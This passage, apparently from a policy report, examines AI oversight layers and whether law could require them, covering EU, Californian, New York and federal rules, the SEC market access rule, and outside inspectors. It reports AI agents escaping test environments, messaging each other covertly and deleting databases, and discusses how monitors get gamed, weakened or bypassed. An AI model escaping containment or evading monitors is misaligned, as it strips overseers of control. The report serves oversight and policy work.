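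The companies' own accounts support part of this. Anthropic left its classifiers out of its hacking tests because they flag so much legitimate hacking work. OpenAI disabled some safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, to measure its models' full capabilities. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

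Neither company's reason applies to a monitor that watches only for attempts to leave the test environment. Such a monitor would affect the score only if the model tried to leave, and then the test would need to stop anyway.

Someone also has to act on what a monitor finds. Agents in OpenAI's tests had been messaging one another through a software storage system since May, and they caused an outage in it in early July, before the intrusion. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. More alerts would have helped little without people who had the time and authority to stop the tests.

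The incidents show that a developer can have a working oversight layer and not use it where its most capable models do their most dangerous work. Chan's remarks do not establish how common such gaps are, and OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring.

### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an oversight layer, and people with legitimate aims sometimes have reason to do so. According to an earlier Fortune report that Gioino cites, Hugging Face used a Chinese open-source model while defending itself against OpenAI's agents, because the guardrails on American models had hindered its work. Those guardrails raised false alarms when the victim of an attack used the models, and an attacker they blocked could have switched models just as easily.

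Businesses that run open-weight agents still have a reason to install an oversight layer, since an agent that deletes a database table by mistake harms the company that runs it. They can also use cheap probes, because they have access to the model's activations. Voluntary layers on open-weight models can therefore reduce accidents, but they offer almost no protection against deliberate misuse, because the people planning it are the least likely to install one.

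### Voluntary promises

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promises to stop developing more capable models under certain conditions even if its rivals carried on. The decision is evidence that a company may not keep a voluntary promise when doing so would put it behind its competitors. It is weaker evidence about oversight layers, because a 1 percent overhead is much easier to bear than a halt in development.

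Companies sometimes do more than they have promised, at least soon after an accident. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's suspension of its hacking tests both followed incidents. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also says it has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not finished its safety work.

How long a layer lasts probably depends on who would notice its removal. If Anthropic withdrew auto mode, customers would face permission requests again and complain. If OpenAI cut its internal monitoring from 20 percent of computing to 5 percent, its research would speed up and few outsiders could tell. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes these safeguards publicly, which makes dropping them entirely more embarrassing. But a company can weaken a monitor gradually by reviewing fewer actions or raising the threshold for an alert.

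### An opening for Scientist AI

No developer appears to have adopted or piloted LawZero's predictor. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate products in 2027 but names no company that has agreed to try one.

Scientist AI has little in common with the layers that have spread most easily. It is meant to recognise many kinds of harm and would probably be expensive to run. Auto mode and Auto-review also already save customers the time they used to spend on approvals. OpenAI's internal monitoring is a better precedent, because OpenAI accepted a large overhead to protect against its own models.

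LawZero could start with the sampled review described earlier, using it on a laboratory's internal agents. If the predictor cost ten times as much per action as the agent itself, checking a random 2 percent of actions would add 20 percent to computing costs, about what OpenAI already pays for monitoring. The laboratory would have to add this to its existing monitoring costs or replace part of a system it knows with one that has no record of catching anything.

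## Whether law could require an oversight layer

As of December 2026, none of the main AI laws in Europe or the United States requires a developer to install a separate AI overseer. They mostly require the developers of the largest models to assess the models' risks, publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. A developer may meet these duties with an oversight layer or with other precautions. A legislature could go further in several ways, and each would require a regulator to measure something different.

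### Four ways to write the rule

The most direct rule would require certain kinds of agents to run behind a separate overseer. To enforce it, a regulator would have to measure coverage, the share of an agent's actions that reach the overseer. Inspectors could compare the agent's record of its actions with the overseer's record of its verdicts, or send harmless dummy commands and check whether the overseer received them. METR has already made estimates of this kind for OpenAI's internal agents. The law would also have to define "separate". If a second copy of the agent counted, a developer could comply by using an overseer with all the same faults as the agent.

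Good coverage achieves little if the overseer performs poorly. A performance standard would address this by capping the miss rate and the false-alarm rate on a specified test. It needs both limits because a layer could meet the first by blocking everything or the second by approving everything.

Such a test needs many cases. If an overseer catches all n harmful cases in a random sample, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that its miss rate on cases of that kind is below m when:

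(1 − m)^n ≤ 0.05

Showing that an overseer meets an error limit of 5 percent requires 59 cases without a mistake, and a limit of 1 percent requires 299. To show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, the overseer would have to approve 2,995 harmless cases in a row. Even a perfect score on Anthropic's 52 real cases would have shown only that auto mode's miss rate was below about 5.6 percent.

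The choice of cases matters even more than their number. Auto mode missed 17 percent of harmful actions in one test and 81 percent in another, so whoever writes the test largely determines which products pass. The regulator would also have to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, or developers could train their overseers on them.

A third kind of law requires a developer to publish a safety plan and follow it. The regulator compares the developer's conduct with its promises, which requires access to internal records but not an agreed test. For example, a developer that promised to check every action by its internal agents but checked only 80 percent would have broken the law. Unless the law also sets minimum contents for the plan, it encourages vague plans, because a developer that promised no checks would not break the law by skipping them.

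Governments can also apply pressure indirectly. They could buy agents only from companies that use an oversight layer, or they could offer a liability shield, which limits what a developer owes for an accident if the developer was running an approved layer. A government buyer can test a product before signing the contract, but a court applying a shield would have to use the developer's own records to establish whether the layer was working on the day of the accident and what its threshold was.

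A liability shield with a low standard could leave victims worse off. Suppose a developer's agents cause $100 million of harm a year and the developer pays for half. It then installs a poor layer that costs $2 million a year and prevents 5 percent of the harm. If the layer qualifies for a complete shield, the developer's annual bill falls from $50 million to $2 million, while the victims' uncompensated losses rise from $50 million to $95 million. A shield therefore needs a performance standard, and layers would have to be tested against it.

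| Form of law | What the regulator must measure | How a developer could comply with little benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Install a separate overseer | Coverage, and whether the overseer is really separate | Use an overseer that approves nearly everything |
| Meet maximum error rates | Misses and false alarms on secret, up-to-date cases | Tune the overseer to the test |
| Publish and follow a plan | Whether conduct matches the plan | Promise very little |
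| Purchasing rules or a liability shield | Whether the product, or the layer on the day of an accident, met the standard | Buy the cheapest layer that qualifies |

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure. Their makers must design them so that a person can understand what they are doing, override their output and stop them. An AI overseer could help that person, but the article does not require one, and an AI overseer alone would not satisfy it.

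Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it until December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay makes little difference to coding agents, because the act does not usually treat work such as tidying a company's database as a high-risk use.

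Article 55 is more relevant to the leading developers. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them, including with simulated attacks, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article does not specify which mitigations a developer must use.

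A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a safety framework and adopt suitable mitigations. They may choose among the chapter's examples, which include filtering the training data, releasing a model in stages, and monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs, as many oversight layers do. Meta declined to sign the code but must still comply with Article 55.

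The Commission could presumably ask for an oversight layer under Article 93. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to adopt mitigation measures and fine a developer that does not. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the act sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Article 93 gives that view some support. But the Commission would have to act against one company at a time, after finding a problem, and would still need a way to judge whether the new oversight layer was good enough.

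### California, New York and Congress

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to write, implement and publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. This presupposes that the developer has some oversight, but the law does not specify what kind. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

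In *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature said that it intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which is a specific technical control but not an overseer.

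New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats California's statement of intent almost word for word, and its main duties also concern transparency and reporting. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments signed in March brought the act closer to SB 53 and gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. The department might use those powers to ask for more detail about how a company monitors its agents, but it would probably struggle to require an overseer that the act never mentions.

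SB 53 also limits its main duties to catastrophic risks, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that deleted orders_tmp, or even a small company's whole database, would cause far less harm than that.

Congress has not passed a comparable law, but several proposals would replace the state ones. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although the order cannot repeal those laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, would have restricted state laws for three years. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on the most advanced models.

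The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes three levels of duty under the bill. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and disclose serious safety incidents. Large developers would also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an annual audit of whether they had done so. The very largest would also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their precautions were adequate. The bill counts precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It does not require an AI overseer or set a maximum miss rate.

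The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting the suspension, and a working oversight layer could presumably be one of them.

The bill would also override closely related state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar measure in Illinois, but states could still regulate the companies that deploy and use AI. A state could therefore probably require a hospital or a bank to run its agents behind an oversight layer, even if it could no longer require the agents' developer to report on safety.

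The House referred HB9925 to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A separate Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A duty of care might eventually lead courts to expect an oversight layer, but only once enough careful developers were using one.

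### What Scientist AI's designers asked for

*Beyond AGI*, a summary published by the United Nations University, gives the impression that Bengio wants a stricter law than any of these. It says his 2025 paper on Scientist AI calls on governments to mandate non-agentic designs for high-stakes uses such as healthcare and finance. A non-agentic system answers questions or makes predictions but does not pursue goals.

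The United Nations University appears to have presented a hope as a policy demand. The executive summary, discussion of guardrails and conclusion of the paper by Bengio and colleagues contain no such demand. In those sections, they write that they hope to persuade researchers, developers and policymakers to favour non-agentic AI. They describe a guardrail as a pragmatic way to manage risk if society goes ahead with powerful agents anyway. They also argue that regulations and treaties can reduce the danger from hostile or uncontrolled superintelligent systems but cannot remove it.

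A mandate for non-agentic designs would, for example, let a hospital use a system that estimates the chance of cancer from a scan, but not an agent that books the follow-up appointment, however good the agent's overseer. A mandate for oversight layers would allow both.

### The market access rule

The United States has already required automatic checks in an industry that competes on speed. In the 2000s, some stockbrokers let customers with fast trading programs send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without passing through the broker's own systems. Traders called this "naked access", and the consultancy Aite Group estimated in 2009 that it accounted for 38 percent of US share trading. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compared it to handing your car keys to a friend without a licence. A faulty program could place thousands of bad orders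 before anyone noticed, and the broker was liable for them.

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, banned brokers from giving customers unfiltered access to exchanges in November 2010. A broker with access to an exchange must have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

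The obvious objection was that checks added delay. Some trading firms make money by reacting a few microseconds before their rivals, so a broker that added checks on its own could lose those customers to one that didn't. A rule that applied to every broker removed most of this disadvantage. In the earlier example of two AI developers, this would be like preventing a lone installer from losing business to its rival. Specialist suppliers also made the checks faster, and some sold hardware that could run them in a few microseconds.

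The rule requires the broker to keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A broker may buy the software from an outside company, but it can't let customers run the checks on their own orders, although it may assign certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker. A similar rule for AI could let a developer buy an overseer from LawZero or another supplier while preventing customers from switching it off. The developer would still not be independent, because, like the broker, it earns more when more actions go through.

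On 1 August 2012, about a year after brokers had to start complying, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new software to one of the eight servers that sent out its orders. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting switched that old function back on, and it kept sending orders to fill customer orders that had already been filled. Knight's system made about 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders.

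Knight's computers sent 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made the problem worse.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, in its first case under the rule. Knight had earlier checks, but no adequate ones at the point where it sent orders to the exchange. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. An oversight layer for AI agents could fail in the same way if an agent could act through a route the layer didn't cover, or if a monitor could raise an alarm but not pause the agent.

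The fine was less than 3 percent of what Knight had already lost, so the loss gave other brokers a much stronger incentive to improve their checks. Because AI developers often bear little of the harm their systems cause, a penalty would have to provide more of the incentive.

In a later case, the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million in 2016 for controls with limits so high that they were ineffective. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill had set its limit at 5 million shares per order, or 63 days of normal trading. The SEC could show the problem with simple division. But if an AI developer set its threshold at a 10 percent chance of harm, an inspector could not tell whether that was too loose without knowing how accurate the overseer's estimates were and how much damage the action could do.

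The comparison with AI fails in other ways too. A stock order has a price, a quantity and a few other details, so ordinary software can check it against fixed limits. An overseer checking the deletion of orders_tmp needs to know what the table is for. The 600-millisecond check described earlier takes 120,000 times as long as a five-microsecond check of a stock order. Exchanges also accept orders only from registered firms, whereas an agent can reach a database, a website or an email account by many routes, and someone can run it on a private computer.

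The rule is more useful as a model for services that many agents' actions have to pass through, such as payment networks, cloud providers and software registries. A law could require a cloud provider to hold any command that would delete both a live database and its backups until somebody confirmed it. Railway could have applied that check to PocketOS's agent without knowing which model had sent the command. The check needs no AI and would also cover agents with no oversight layer. It would not catch subtle sabotage, because a cloud provider can't easily tell a sound change to a company's payment code from a harmful one.

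### Objections to a mandate

The most serious practical objection is that there is no accepted test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the audits, evaluations of severe risk and purchasing rules in OpenAI's proposed federal framework all rely on methods that do not yet exist. In a July letter about slowing AI development, more than a thousand AI workers similarly wrote that the technical tools and regulations needed to manage a rapid acceleration did not exist (The Star, *More than 1,000 AI workers urge safeguards to slow AI development*, 2026).

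The FRONTIER Act would partly avoid this problem by having each verification organisation propose its own tests and measurements when it applies for a licence. Work could then begin before experts agree on a standard test. But two verifiers could use different tests, so their results might not be comparable, and a developer could choose the verifier whose methods suited it best. An installation rule would need less agreement, since a regulator can measure coverage now. The regulator could at first require developers to report misses and false alarms, then set maximum rates after seeing the results.

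Critics may also expect companies to comply with a mandate only superficially, and the Merrill Lynch case shows that some would. A regulator could make this harder with unannounced tests. Inspectors could insert dangerous-looking commands, as Anthropic did in its study of human testers, as long as the commands could not cause damage. A sham overseer would fail quickly, but a layer tuned to plainly destructive commands might pass unless the inspectors also wrote subtler cases, which takes expertise and money.

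A detailed rule could preserve an outdated design. If a law in 2023 had required a text classifier on every chatbot, companies might still be paying for classifiers that are poorly suited to agents. The SEC avoided this by specifying what a broker's controls had to prevent and leaving the technology to the broker. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have officials review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year, and would take away a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Under a broad requirement, however, a company may not know whether its layer is adequate until after an accident.

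Smaller developers would find any mandate harder to afford. Compliance costing $5 million a year would take 10 percent of a company's revenue if it earned $50 million, but only 0.1 percent if it earned $5 billion. The FRONTIER Act therefore applies its licensed-verifier provisions only to companies that, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. New York's law also exempts smaller companies from its main duties, and the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) puts the revenue threshold at $500 million.

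Exemptions for small companies make sense only while the most dangerous models are expensive to build. The California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might in future pose significant catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its size and computing thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, officials could not extend the rules to it without a new act of Congress.

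An oversight requirement would be hardest to enforce on open-weight models and foreign developers, because users can remove an open-weight model's oversight layer and a country's law has little effect on a developer that doesn't do business there. The EU partly addresses the second problem by applying its AI Act to any company that offers a model on the European market. Checks by payment networks and cloud providers would also catch some actions by agents that no regulator could reach. Neither measure would stop someone from using an unguarded model to write malware on a private computer. Most rules about AI have the same weakness, though, and a mandate would still reduce accidents at the companies whose agents do most of the commercial work.

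A mandate could also push every developer towards the same approved overseer, with the risk of simultaneous failure described earlier. The regulator could reduce that risk by approving several overseers with different designs and requiring companies to share what each one missed. But the regulator would have to test each one, and some would probably be worse than the best one.

Most of these objections are stronger against a law that specifies a design or a fixed error rate than against one that requires some overseer, complete records and surprise tests. The less specific law would be much easier to enforce at present, and it would produce the evidence needed to write the more specific one. Requiring Scientist AI would be premature while nobody has a working version to test.

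### Inspectors inside the companies

For a mandate to deter developers from skipping an oversight layer, the expected penalty needs to exceed the layer's cost. In the earlier example, a layer cost $39 million a year with a 1 percent compute overhead and $135 million with a 25 percent overhead. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter a developer from skipping either. The FRONTIER Act's penalties run to $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million over a year. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance of discovering that a required layer was missing, the expected penalty would be $73 million, enough to make the cheaper layer worthwhile but not the more expensive one. A 40 percent chance would raise the expected penalty to $146 million, enough for both.

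Inspectors are therefore as important as fines, and two developers have voluntarily begun giving outside evaluators access. *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, announced that Anthropic had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

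People with this kind of access could check much of what an installation rule would require. They could compare the agents' records with the overseer's, find out who can change the threshold, and see what happens after an alarm. An outside auditor who visited once a year would have more trouble discovering that a company had switched off a monitor for a particular test.

But bank examiners have legal powers, so a bank can't end an examination because it dislikes the findings. The evaluators have access because the companies agreed to it. Companies can also redact the most important material. When METR assessed how much Anthropic's research was speeding up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may have been a good reason, but readers could not judge the evidence for themselves.

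The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a legal right to see unredacted material at any time. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Developers would hire their own verifiers, which creates a conflict of interest, so the bill includes rules on conflicts and funding and requires an annual government report on the verifiers' independence. A regulator could go further by assigning verifiers to companies and paying them from a common fee, so that a strict verifier would not risk losing its client.

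National inspectors can't examine a laboratory in another country. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for an international body to oversee advanced AI that can carry out cyberattacks. According to Reuters, they want such models to start out isolated from external networks and under independent oversight. They argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety measures with no formal means of enforcement.

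The proposed international regulator would set standards for containment (the measures that keep a model inside its test environment) and maintain a register of failures. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) reports that the signatories want companies to report every security incident involving a containment failure, with the details eventually made public. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said they drafted it after talking to people who work on AI and on security.

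The proposal concerns containment more than AI overseers, and containment is easier to inspect. An inspector can try to reach the internet from inside a test environment and get a clear result within minutes. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. Even if he is right, a containment standard would address such failures.

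A register could also help regulators write a performance standard for oversight layers. If each report stated whether an overseer received the harmful action and what verdict it gave, investigators could separate failures of coverage from failures of judgement. Regulators could also use the reported cases in their tests. They could not calculate a miss rate from a register of failures alone, because it would leave out the harmful actions that overseers blocked. Companies would have to report those as well.

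No government has yet agreed to create the body. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" that would regulate how models are tested and released, and would collect incident reports. Unless governments let such a board enter laboratories and impose penalties, it would depend on the voluntary cooperation that the scientists consider inadequate.
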